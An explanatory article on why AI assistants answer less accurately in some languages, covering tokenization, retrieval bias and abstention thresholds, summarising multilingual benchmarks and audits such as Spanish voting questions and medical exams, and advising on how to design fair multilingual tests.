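# Unequal accuracy of AI assistants across the languages their users write in

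## How the user's language affects each step of an answer

AI assistants accept questions in dozens of languages, but they do not answer equally well in all of them. An *assistant* is the whole deployed product, which includes a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to continue text) and its instructions, search, document store, filters and interface. The *query language* is the language the user writes the question in. The *documentation language* is the language of most of the documents the assistant relies on. Testers look for unequal treatment by asking the assistant *parallel questions*, which have the same meaning and correct answer in several languages. The *language gap* is the difference between two query languages in a stated measure, such as the share of correct answers, and is given in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

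A technician might ask in Hindi how often a certain compressor needs service. The manufacturer published the manual only in English, and a single line in it gives the interval as every 500 operating hours. Getting from the Hindi question to a Hindi answer takes at least seven operations, and language can reduce accuracy at any of them.

### Why the manual is in English

In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler compared the number of people who speak each language with the number of web addresses in it. Nearly half of the addresses are in English. The languages of other wealthy countries also have plenty, while those of low- and middle-income countries have few, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them.

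Other counts differ a little because they measure different things. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports two measurements from July 2026: English was the language of about 49.6% of websites but 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use as training text. Neither measurement counts words. The mismatch between shares of pages and shares of speakers is clearest in the figures for individual languages. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English has 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers, while German has 5.7% of the pages and 1.6% of the speakers. Chinese has 5.6% of the pages for 14.3% of the speakers, and Arabic has 0.7% for 4.1%.

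Hindi is more underrepresented online than any of these languages. Roughly 600 million people speak it as a first or second language, yet W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by CSS frameworks* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of the websites whose language W3Techs has identified use it. *Chitrakshara* (2026) puts Hindi's share of Common Crawl at 0.2%.

This is partly historical, since English made up almost 80% of the web in the 1990s, according to *Bridging Language Gaps*, a survey of search across languages (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025). Another cause is that manufacturers write manuals in the language their engineers use and pay for translation only where they expect a return. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that much technical knowledge is written down only in particular languages.

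A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text available for training and testing, however many people speak it. This is a matter of degree. Hindi's 0.2% of Common Crawl's roughly 50 billion pages would be about 100 million pages, far more than exist for Santali, another language of India. A language's share of the web is also only a proxy for what a model learns from. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) notes that English also has a disproportionate share of the high-quality text that goes into leading models. For the technician, the scarcity of Hindi text affects both the documents and the software that has to connect a Hindi question to them.

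### Splitting the question into tokens

Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, chunks from a fixed list that typically has 100,000 to 250,000 entries. Developers usually build the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, adding each merged pair to the list until it is full. If the sample is mostly English, most of the merged pairs come from English, so a common English word becomes one token while an equally common Hindi word may be split into several.

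*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares token counts across languages using 2,009 professionally translated sentences. Each language's ratio is the number of tokens it needs for these sentences divided by the number English needs, so English is 1. The Hinglish row (Hindi in Latin letters, often with English words mixed in) uses a separate set of social media posts.

| Language | GPT-4 tokenizer | GPT-4o tokenizer | Sarvam-30B tokenizer |
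|---|---|---|---|
| Hinglish | 1.36 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

GPT-4's tokenizer averages about one character per token for Hindi, which is written in Devanagari script. The GPT-4o tokenizer, which OpenAI's own software library also assigns to GPT-5, eliminated most of the extra tokens for Hindi but none for Santali. The tokenizer from Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages, shows that the extra tokens for Odia and Santali resulted largely from the choice of what to include in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Script is only part of the explanation, since Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs between 1.78 and 1.96 times as many tokens as English on these three tokenizers.

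Many Indian users type Hindi in Latin letters, which uses fewer tokens with some models but more with others. The same text takes 0.40 times as many tokens in Latin letters as in Devanagari with GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's and 1.23 times as many with Sarvam-30B's.

Extra tokens make an answer more expensive, because providers charge per token, and slower, because the model produces it token by token. For a hypothetical support bot with 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o, Arimbur and colleagues estimate costs of about 56,600 rupees in English, 89,100 in Hindi and 283,600 in Odia. They assume that the whole conversation is in the user's language; fixed instructions in English would shrink the difference.

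Tokens also use up the *context window*, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, tested technical help with 120 short texts about errors in Python programs. Hindi needed 1.72 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, so a 128,000-token window held only as much in Hindi as about 74,000 tokens would in English. The texts kept error names and code in English, as programmers normally do. The study checked the effect of this habit in Bengali, where the token ratio was higher when texts with much English were excluded. Ordinary prose and technical text can therefore give different ratios for the same language.

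The extra tokens matter little for the technician, because the question is one sentence and the manual page is in English. Only the question, the answer and any earlier messages in the conversation take up more tokens. This would become a problem in a long troubleshooting session, where the earliest messages may drop out of the context window sooner than they would in English. A high token count also doesn't imply a wrong answer. Neither team measured answer quality, but da Silva and Eicher (2026) did in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, and they found no conclusive link between token counts and how well models understood a text.

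### Recalling stored knowledge

The model could now answer from *stored knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training. This is unreliable for one compressor's service interval in any language, because the training text may contain the fact only a few times or not at all. Even if the training text included the manual, the model might give the interval when asked in English but not when asked in Hindi.

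The reason is that the model learns from sequences of tokens, not from language-neutral facts, and the Hindi words for "service interval" consist of tokens that may never have occurred near that 500. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) isolated this cause by training models on two copies of English that had the same grammar and the same division into tokens but separate token numbers. Learning a fact in one copy gave the models practically no help with it in the other. Separate tokens are thus enough to prevent knowledge from transferring between languages, but it is less clear whether they account for most of the problem in a commercial assistant. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and real languages do share some tokens, such as digits and product names.

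A model may store a fact separately for each language even when it answers correctly in both, as *Skill Issue* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. A model that answers wrongly in Hindi may still have the fact. In the experiments in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), guiding a model through other languages produced facts that it had not given when asked directly. Models may also work through another language unprompted. According to *XLGoBench* (2026), most models tend to write out their reasoning in English even when the problem is in another language.

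### Finding the right page

The usual way to avoid depending on the model's memory is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the system finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. The operator splits the manual in advance into passages, often of 100 to 300 words. When a question comes in, a *retriever* fetches candidate passages and a *reranker* reorders them before the model reads them.

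The oldest retrievers give a passage a high score if it contains the query's words, especially the rare ones. As Goworek and colleagues point out, this requires the query and document to be in the same language, so a Hindi question needs to be translated first. Without translation, almost the only thing the question and the English page can share is the compressor's model number, if the technician types it in Latin letters. That number may well appear on every page of the manual.

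Newer retrievers compare meanings. An *embedding model* turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes the vectors of the passages beforehand. It then ranks them by their similarity to the vector of the question, typically the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

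Here q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of a passage. The value is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ideally, a Hindi question and its English translation would get the same vector, but the vectors also encode some information about the language itself. According to *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), this gives passages in the query's language a similarity advantage, so they can displace more relevant passages in other languages.

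How much this harms the technician depends on what else is in the document store. A Hindi sales brochure for the same compressor could outrank the page with the interval. If the store holds only English text, the main risk is that all the similarity scores are lower than they would be for an English question. The manual's language also matters. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) finds that retrievers generally favour documents in the query language, except that English documents often do as well or better. So the technician is probably better off with an English manual than with one that exists only in Japanese.

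The reranker compares the question with each passage more slowly and in finer detail. An embedding model processes the question and passage separately, whereas a common type of reranker, the *cross-encoder*, processes them together and can relate each word of one to each word of the other. This takes too much computation for a whole document store, so the reranker handles only a shortlist. In the set-up that Wang and colleagues studied, the retriever fetched 50 passages and the reranker passed on five. They found that rerankers also favour English and the query language. The cut-off makes this bias serious. If the page with the interval ranks tenth, the model does not receive it, and the technician gets an answer based on five passages that do not contain the figure.

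### Reading the English page and writing the Hindi answer

The model now has a Hindi question and an English passage. It has to recognise that the line about 500 operating hours answers the question, and then state that answer in Hindi. Scoring only the final answer doesn't show which of these two steps failed.

Researchers have tested reading a passage and writing the answer separately. Da Silva and Eicher kept the question and answer in English and changed only the language of the passage, to test reading alone. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) gave models the right passage in various languages and also counted answers that were correct but in the wrong language. The models extracted information from foreign-language passages surprisingly well but were much weaker at writing a full answer in the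 user's language. These were small models from 2024, so the gap may differ in current ones, but the distinction between reading and writing applies to any model.

The technician's passage is in English, the language that models handle best, so the assistant is more likely to make a mistake in writing the answer than in reading the passage. It may reply in English, which helps only technicians who read English. It may pick a Hindi term that nobody in the workshop uses. It may also drop a qualifier, such as "operating" from a service interval given in operating hours. A compressor that runs eight hours a day would then be serviced after three weeks instead of two months.

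### Passing the filters

Most deployed assistants also have filters. Some check the question before the search begins, and others check the draft answer. A *refusal* is a response that declines to help because of a rule or a safety or scope restriction. A safety filter might misclassify a harmless Hindi phrase about releasing pressure as dangerous, or a scope filter might fail to recognise that the question is about compressors. An *abstention* is a response that gives no answer because the system is not confident enough. The technician may see the same apology in both cases, but refusals and abstentions require different fixes to the system.

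Lower similarity scores can also cause an assistant to abstain when it has the right source. Suppose the operator tuned the assistant on English questions and set it to answer only if the best passage scores at least 0.70. If a question scores 0.78 against the right page in English but 0.64 in Hindi, the assistant answers only the English speaker, even though the retriever found the right page both times. Goworek and colleagues list thresholds that adapt to the language among the remedies for this kind of scoring bias.

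*Coverage* is the share of questions that receive a substantive answer, right or wrong. Accuracy figures can mislead without it. Suppose an assistant is asked the same 100 questions in English and in Hindi. In English it answers 95 and gets 90 right, and in Hindi it answers 70 and gets 66 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is about 95% in English and 94% in Hindi. On all 100 questions, its accuracy is 90% in English and 66% in Hindi, a language gap of 24 points.

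### Wrong, different or clumsy

People who complain that an assistant is "worse in Hindi" may mean that it is less accurate, answering fewer of the same questions correctly than it does in English. Or they may mean that it tells Hindi and English speakers different things, or that its Hindi is stilted.

Accuracy and consistency across languages are separate measures. An assistant that gives the same wrong figure, 250 hours, in both English and Hindi is consistent but inaccurate. It can also be equally accurate in both languages and still give conflicting answers. Let *b* be the number of questions it gets right only in English and *c* the number it gets right only in Hindi, out of *n*. The language gap in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, while the share of questions on which the two versions disagree is at least (*b* + *c*)/*n*. If *b* and *c* are both 20 out of 100, the gap is zero, but the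 answers conflict on at least 40 questions. Someone still has to check the manual to find out which figure is wrong.

Wording is a separate matter. Stilted Hindi that says "every 500 operating hours" still gives the technician the correct interval, although it may make them trust the assistant less. Smooth, idiomatic Hindi with the wrong interval is more dangerous, because a technician who cannot read the English manual has no easy way to notice the error.

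## What published tests show about accuracy across languages

Two kinds of published test measure how much accuracy people lose by writing in a language other than English. Exam-style benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, given to a model in many languages. In audits, researchers ask an assistant questions a real user might ask, usually with web search on, and check the answers. On a standard exam, the best models now score almost as well in Hindi or Yoruba as in English. But six models with web search gave complete and correct answers about voting much less often in Spanish than in English, although Spanish has far more text online than Hindi or Yoruba.

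### General exam questions

The best-known exam of this kind is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. The model only has to choose the right option, without searching for anything or writing an answer that a user could act on.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for four Claude models as of November 2026. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English.

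| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

These figures are percentages of a model's English score, not shares of correct answers. If Fable 5.2 answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, its 98.5% in Yoruba would mean it answered a little under 89% correctly, a gap of about 1.4 points.

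Haiku 5.5, the small model, does much worse in Yoruba. If it also got 90% right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, so its error rate would more than double, from 10% to about 22%. This matters because many people who use an assistant never reach the strongest model. A business that answers thousands of routine questions a day has good reason to pick a small model, which is cheaper and faster, and it may well do so after reading only the model's English answers. Yoruba speakers then lose the most accuracy. Anthropic ran all four models at the highest reasoning setting, which few operators would pay for on routine questions, and the gaps could be different at cheaper settings.

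The scores also exclude questions that safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer. Anthropic says these make up no more than 1.7% of the questions for any score, but Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba is itself only 1.5%. Suppose the exam has 1,000 questions and the model gets 90% right in English, with none excluded. If 17 questions were excluded in Yoruba, the model would have about 871 right answers there, compared with 900 in English. Its Yoruba score would then be 96.8% of the English one, a shortfall of 3.2%, or about twice the published figure. If the 17 questions were excluded in English instead, the model would have very slightly more right answers in Yoruba. Anthropic gives only the upper limit, so the true shortfall could be anywhere in this range.

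Figures from OpenAI and Google are hard to compare with this table. OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025 on MMLU questions professionally translated into 13 languages. MultiLingual's *GPT-5* reports that the reasoning version scored about the same as OpenAI's earlier o3, slightly better in some languages and slightly worse in others. That comparison doesn't show how GPT-5's own accuracy varies between languages. Google DeepMind gives averages for its open Gemma 4 models on MMMLU, another multilingual version of MMLU, ranging from 88.4% for the 31B model to 67.4% for the small E2B model. An average over many languages doesn't show the differences between them, but these averages do show again how much less accurate a small model can be.

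OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes MMMLU as saturated because the top models all score close to the maximum. OpenAI's alternative, IndQA, has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life, which 261 Indian experts helped to write in 12 languages. Each language has its own questions, so OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare languages. A lower score in Odia than in Tamil could mean that the Odia questions were harder.

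### Medical questions

Gaps are larger in medicine, at least for some models. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 items in each of nine languages. The items began as machine translations of English questions, and two medical experts fluent in both languages checked and corrected each one. On multiple-choice questions and items asking whether one medical statement follows from another, average accuracy was lower than in English in all eight other languages. The gap was 2.1 to 3.8 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 points in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 points in Zulu.

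Most of the loss came from the weaker models. The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more digital text. They averaged 79% to 84% in those three languages, while none of the open or medically specialised models averaged more than 60%. Several of the open models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

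Models with similar overall scores could have very different gaps between languages. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, both averaged about 65% across the nine languages, but Qwen lost 26.8 points in the three lower-resource languages while Gemma lost 9.7. The three models with specialised medical training still lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points.

Other items in *HealMed* ask for a written answer, which a language model grades from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the better-resourced languages and 4.35 in the others, so it showed no gap by this measure. Across all ten models tested this way, 10.3% of English answers scored below 3, compared with 47.2% of Swahili answers and 59.7% of Zulu answers. Problems with medical terminology were the most common language fault, affecting half of the Swahili answers and almost two thirds of the Zulu ones.

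Part of a measured gap can come from the translation rather than the model. The team found that scores on the corrected questions differed from scores on the original machine translations by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, after an adjustment for small shifts in English. The corrections raised some scores and lowered others. Differences of that size would be enough to hide a gap like those of the proprietary models or produce a false one.

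The original language of the exam also matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models in 12 languages on medical datasets, some originally in English and others in Spanish. On the English datasets, models did significantly worse in most other languages, including well-resourced ones. On the Spanish datasets, the differences among well-resourced languages were notably smaller. So a gap of a few points between English and German on a translated exam may arise partly because English speakers wrote it. This is a much less likely explanation for the gap in Zulu, because Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu stayed far behind whichever language the questions came from, and the 28.9-point loss in Zulu remained after experts had corrected the translations.

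### Voting questions in English and Spanish

Exam questions rarely resemble what people ask an assistant. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a more realistic test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation. In June 2026, the researchers tested six models in their default free versions, with web search enabled, on 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states. They put each question to each model once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 questions were neutral, such as whether a voter can vote by mail, and five were leading questions built on false or disputed claims.

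The researchers first compiled a full answer to every neutral question from official sources. A language model compared each response with this reference and flagged possible errors, and then seven analysts assigned one of four grades:

- accurate, specific and clear: current, correct and complete for what the question asks;
- ambiguous, hedging or incomplete: correct at its core, but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected;
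- outdated: dates from a past election, or a law that has since changed, given as current;
- verifiably inaccurate: in conflict with the reference answer, or containing an invented requirement, deadline, document or contact.

For neutral questions, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish, a gap of 16 points. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones. The rest of the gap, nearly two thirds of it, came from answers that were correct but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot. Counting these incomplete answers as accurate narrows the gap to about 6 points (roughly 88% in English and 82% in Spanish).

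The stricter standard seems right for voting, because a voter who follows an incomplete answer can lose their vote. Even a common question can produce one. When the researchers asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, 77% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. Spanish answers were about as long as English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation added to the confusion, for instance by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

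All six models did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

English results were a poor guide to Spanish results, both for models and for states. Gemini was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.5 in English, but its accuracy fell about three times as much in Spanish. Pennsylvania had the highest accuracy in English, 82%, but only 57% in Spanish, and Minnesota fell from 77% to 50%. Models were not clearly more accurate in states where more people speak Spanish.

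One possible cause is that the models sometimes didn't search. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably didn't search in these cases. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers lacked citations. When the models did cite sources, they used much the same mix of government, news and other sites in both languages.

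The gap almost disappeared when the question contained a false claim, which the models refuted in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. This is probably because journalists have already debunked the best-known election rumours many times, whereas answering a question about this year's absentee-ballot rules requires a particular, current page. The models often missed changes to the rules. For example, state law had temporarily replaced Arizona's deadline for correcting a mismatched signature, but five of the six models gave the old one in at least one of the two languages.

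One weakness of the audit is that the researchers ran each question only once per model and language, and a model can give a different answer the next time. GPT-5.5's drop of 7 points amounts to 11 answers out of 150, so a second run might make it noticeably smaller or larger. Chance is less likely to explain the overall gap, because scores fell for all six models, several by 20 points or more.

The researchers queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the public apps. They had to type the questions for Meta's model into its chatbot by hand, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. They picked the ten states partly because those states' rules had changed or faced legal challenges, which makes outdated answers more likely than in a typical state.

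Analysts could also have introduced error by grading one language more strictly. The team re-examined 300 responses side by side, choosing the questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most. This was a good way to find false differences caused by uneven grading, but it could easily miss real differences that uneven grading had hidden.

An earlier test of the same kind used much older models. In 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported how five models answered 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask, in both English and Spanish. Fact-checkers found inaccurate information in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones, although the methods summary gives half and 40%. Some of the Spanish answers were about the wrong country. For example, when asked in Spanish what the Arizona legal term "federal only" voter means, Llama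 3 described voting in Mexico.

The two tests used different questions and grades, so they don't establish a trend. For example, Proof News counted a broken link as an inaccuracy. Its 9-point gap in inaccurate answers is closest in kind to the 6-point gap in outdated or inaccurate answers in 2026, not the 16-point gap in complete answers.

### Audits in which English has no clear advantage

Other audits suggest that English speakers don't always get the best answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least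 one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors. The EBU concluded that assistants misrepresent the news whatever the language.

These results are good evidence that English speakers have problems too, but weak evidence that speakers of every language have them equally, because the headline figures combine all 14 languages. An overall failure rate of 45% could mean 45% in every language, or 30% in some and 60% in others.

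NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in seven languages on false claims in the news for *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025). The failure rate was 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. English was in the middle, 9 points worse than French.

NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts both answers containing false claims and non-responses as failures. A chatbot that often declined to answer in one language could therefore have the same failure rate as one that often repeated propaganda in another, though the harm would be quite different.

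According to NewsGuard, chatbots rely on whatever content is most plentiful in the language of the question, and state media supply much of that content in Russian and Chinese. This would also explain why English sometimes does worse. Euronews (2025) describes a test by the French newspaper Les Echos in which the chatbot of the French company Mistral repeated false claims about France, President Emmanuel Macron and his wife 58% of the time in English and 31% of the time in French. Presumably, French has more careful reporting on French affairs. If so, chatbots are more accurate in the language with the best sources on the topic, which for many topics is English.

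NewsGuard's more recent test supports this in part. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China. Given prompts like those ordinary users write, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. For example, Mistral's chatbot correctly denied in English that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but in Mandarin it said they had and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

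However, three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. The results for individual chatbots are also based on very few answers, since each got 20 such prompts per language. Lin and Blachez rank Meta's rise from 10% to 25% as the biggest gap, but that is a rise from two answers to five.

### Why high exam scores and poor answers can coexist

These percentages can't be ranked together because they measure different things. A like-for-like comparison would put parallel questions to the same assistant with the same settings and apply the same grading standard in each language. The voting audit comes fairly close, but its 16-point gap includes missing details, while NewsGuard's 2025 rates include missing answers and the EBU's 45% includes poor sourcing. The two NewsGuard audits can't be used to measure change over time either. The Chinese figure fell from 51% in 2025 to 33%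 in 2026, but the first figure includes non-responses, the second covers only false information, and the audits tested different sets of claims.

The exam results and the voting audit can both be right, because an exam tests only part of what an assistant does to answer a question. Each Global-MMLU question lists four options, so the model only has to know enough to recognise the correct one, and the subjects are mostly stable ones that many books and websites cover. To answer a voting question, an assistant has to decide whether to search, find the current rule, notice the exceptions and explain all of this in clear Spanish. The technician in the compressor example needs one figure from one manual, and a score of 99.4% in Hindi on general exam questions is weak evidence that the assistant will find it.

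A small difference in one of these steps can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose a model understands English and Spanish equally well, and in both languages gives a complete answer 75% of the time when it searches and 10% when it doesn't. If it searches for 97 of 100 English questions but only 83 of 100 Spanish ones, about 73 of the English answers and 64 of the Spanish ones will be complete, a gap of 9 points.

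The two tests also have no models in common. The voting audit tested free default versions, and Anthropic's table covers newer models, so some of the contrast could be due to progress. But Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores 99.0% of its English result on the Spanish exam, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, lost 14 points in Spanish on voting questions. A newer version alone is unlikely to account for all of that difference. Giving one current assistant both the exam and the voting questions would test this directly.

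## Choosing languages, writing questions and deciding how many are needed

Finding out whether a particular assistant works as well in Hindi as in English usually requires a new test, because published results cover other questions and often other models. Several mistakes that can ruin such a test happen before the assistant answers any questions.

### Which languages to test

A tester can start with usage logs, which show the languages people already write in. But the logs leave out people who tried the assistant in their own language, got poor answers and gave up or switched to English. Suppose 30% of a company's technicians prefer Hindi, but only 4% of the logged questions are in Hindi. The technicians may be happy to write in English, or they may have learned that the assistant answers poorly in Hindi, and the log can't show which. The tester therefore also needs figures on the languages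 preferred by the people the operator means to serve, from staff records, customer lists or a census, and should talk to some of those missing from the log.

Logs can also misrecord the language people write in, because language-detection software may count Hindi in Latin letters as English. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 analysis of social media in which about 93% of native Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin letters and only 3% in Devanagari. Those figures are old and describe posts, not questions to an assistant, but a Hindi test entirely in Devanagari could miss much of what Hindi speakers type. Published benchmarks often leave out romanized text. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) points out that three well-known ones, XQuAD, IndicQA and MLQA, contain none.

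The script can change the result considerably. *Script Gap* (2025) gave five models the same health messages in Indian scripts and in Latin letters, and the models scored an average of 5.4 points lower in Latin letters. On messages from real users, where the content also varied, some models lost 20 to 30 points in Kannada and Telugu. It makes sense to test Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters as separate languages.

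Accuracy in one language does not reliably predict accuracy in another. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that choose among fixed options, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 scored 13.6 to 17.8 points lower in Tamil than in English, while the other 17 scored 2.9 to 5.7 points lower. In Malay, the average drop was only 1.6 points. An operator using a Qwen3.8 model who tested Malay to represent Southeast Asia would have missed the problem in Tamil. A tester with money for only a few languages should include the ones with the largest intended audience and at least one in which they expect the model to do poorly.

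### Translated questions or questions from native speakers

Parallel questions are the only way to isolate the effect of language. If the assistant gives the right service interval in English and the wrong one in Hindi, the difficulty of the topic can't explain the difference, because the topic is the same. The weakness of parallel questions is that they are written in English first, so they cover what English speakers ask about, in the order and style English speakers use.

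How much it matters whether a test is translated or written in the local language depends on the subject. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues compared a machine-translated version of the MMLU exam with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models. Where the local test covered a similar curriculum, agreement was highest, and the two tests would rank a random pair of models in the same order roughly 19 times out of 20. For questions about Swedish people and events, this fell to about three times out of four. Once the team had accounted for a model's size and general ability in Swedish, its score on the translated exam did not significantly help predict how well it knew Swedish facts. The Swedish facts test was also the only one with free-form answers, which may explain part of the difference.

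Questions from native speakers reflect real use. The tester can take them from logs, after removing personal details, or ask people who do the job to write what they would ask, without showing them the English set. However, a lower score on these questions no longer shows that the model handles the language worse. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined the errors of one large Qwen model on INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the errors came from missing knowledge, not from misreading the question, so the model might have done just as badly in English.

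A sound audit therefore uses both kinds, and it can also translate the native questions into English to separate the effect of language from the effect of subject matter. Suppose an assistant scores 85% on questions written in English and 70% on questions written in Hindi. If it scores 72% on the Hindi questions after they are translated into English, language accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. The rest comes from what Hindi speakers ask about, perhaps older machines or local suppliers that the document store doesn't cover. Hindi speakers still get worse answers, but improving the model's Hindi wouldn't help them much.

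### How translation creates and hides gaps

Faulty translations can make a model seem less accurate in a language than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. The marking software had misread numbers in French format, and fixing that added 10 points in French. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points in French and 2.0 in English, which left a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

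The mistranslations were easy to overlook. A German version of a question about how many girls were not in the scouts left out the "not". In another translation, "5 less" became "5 times less". The English originals had problems too, and the team reworded 22 of the 250. One question about how long it would take to prepare some potatoes didn't specify whether the answer should be in minutes or seconds.

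These corrections did not remove every gap. On the corrected test, the smaller GPT OSS 20B still scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Translation errors are therefore a good reason to check a gap before believing it, but not a reason to assume it is false.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect more generally, using machine-translated exams in European languages. Models were about 6 to 8 points less likely to answer correctly when a translation contained at least one error, even after the team accounted for whether the same model had solved the English original. GPT-5.2, one of the models used to annotate errors, found them in the translations behind 63% of the results, which implies an overall loss of about 4 points. This is a correlation, and the annotating models often disagreed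 with professional translators about where the errors were. The ranking of models hardly changed because all of them lost similar amounts, but the errors still matter when measuring a language gap, which depends on absolute scores.

Machine translation can also make a test too easy. Du and colleagues tested 25 models on the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. Average accuracy was higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. On Belebele, a reading test, the accuracy gap between English and Tamil was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, found that accuracy was no lower on machine translations than on human ones.

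Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translations stay close to the English wording, which other models process more accurately than natural text. If so, the smaller gap is misleading. But some of the human translations may have contained mistakes, as those in MGSM did, which would make the larger gap misleading instead. A bilingual person has to read the questions, because the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

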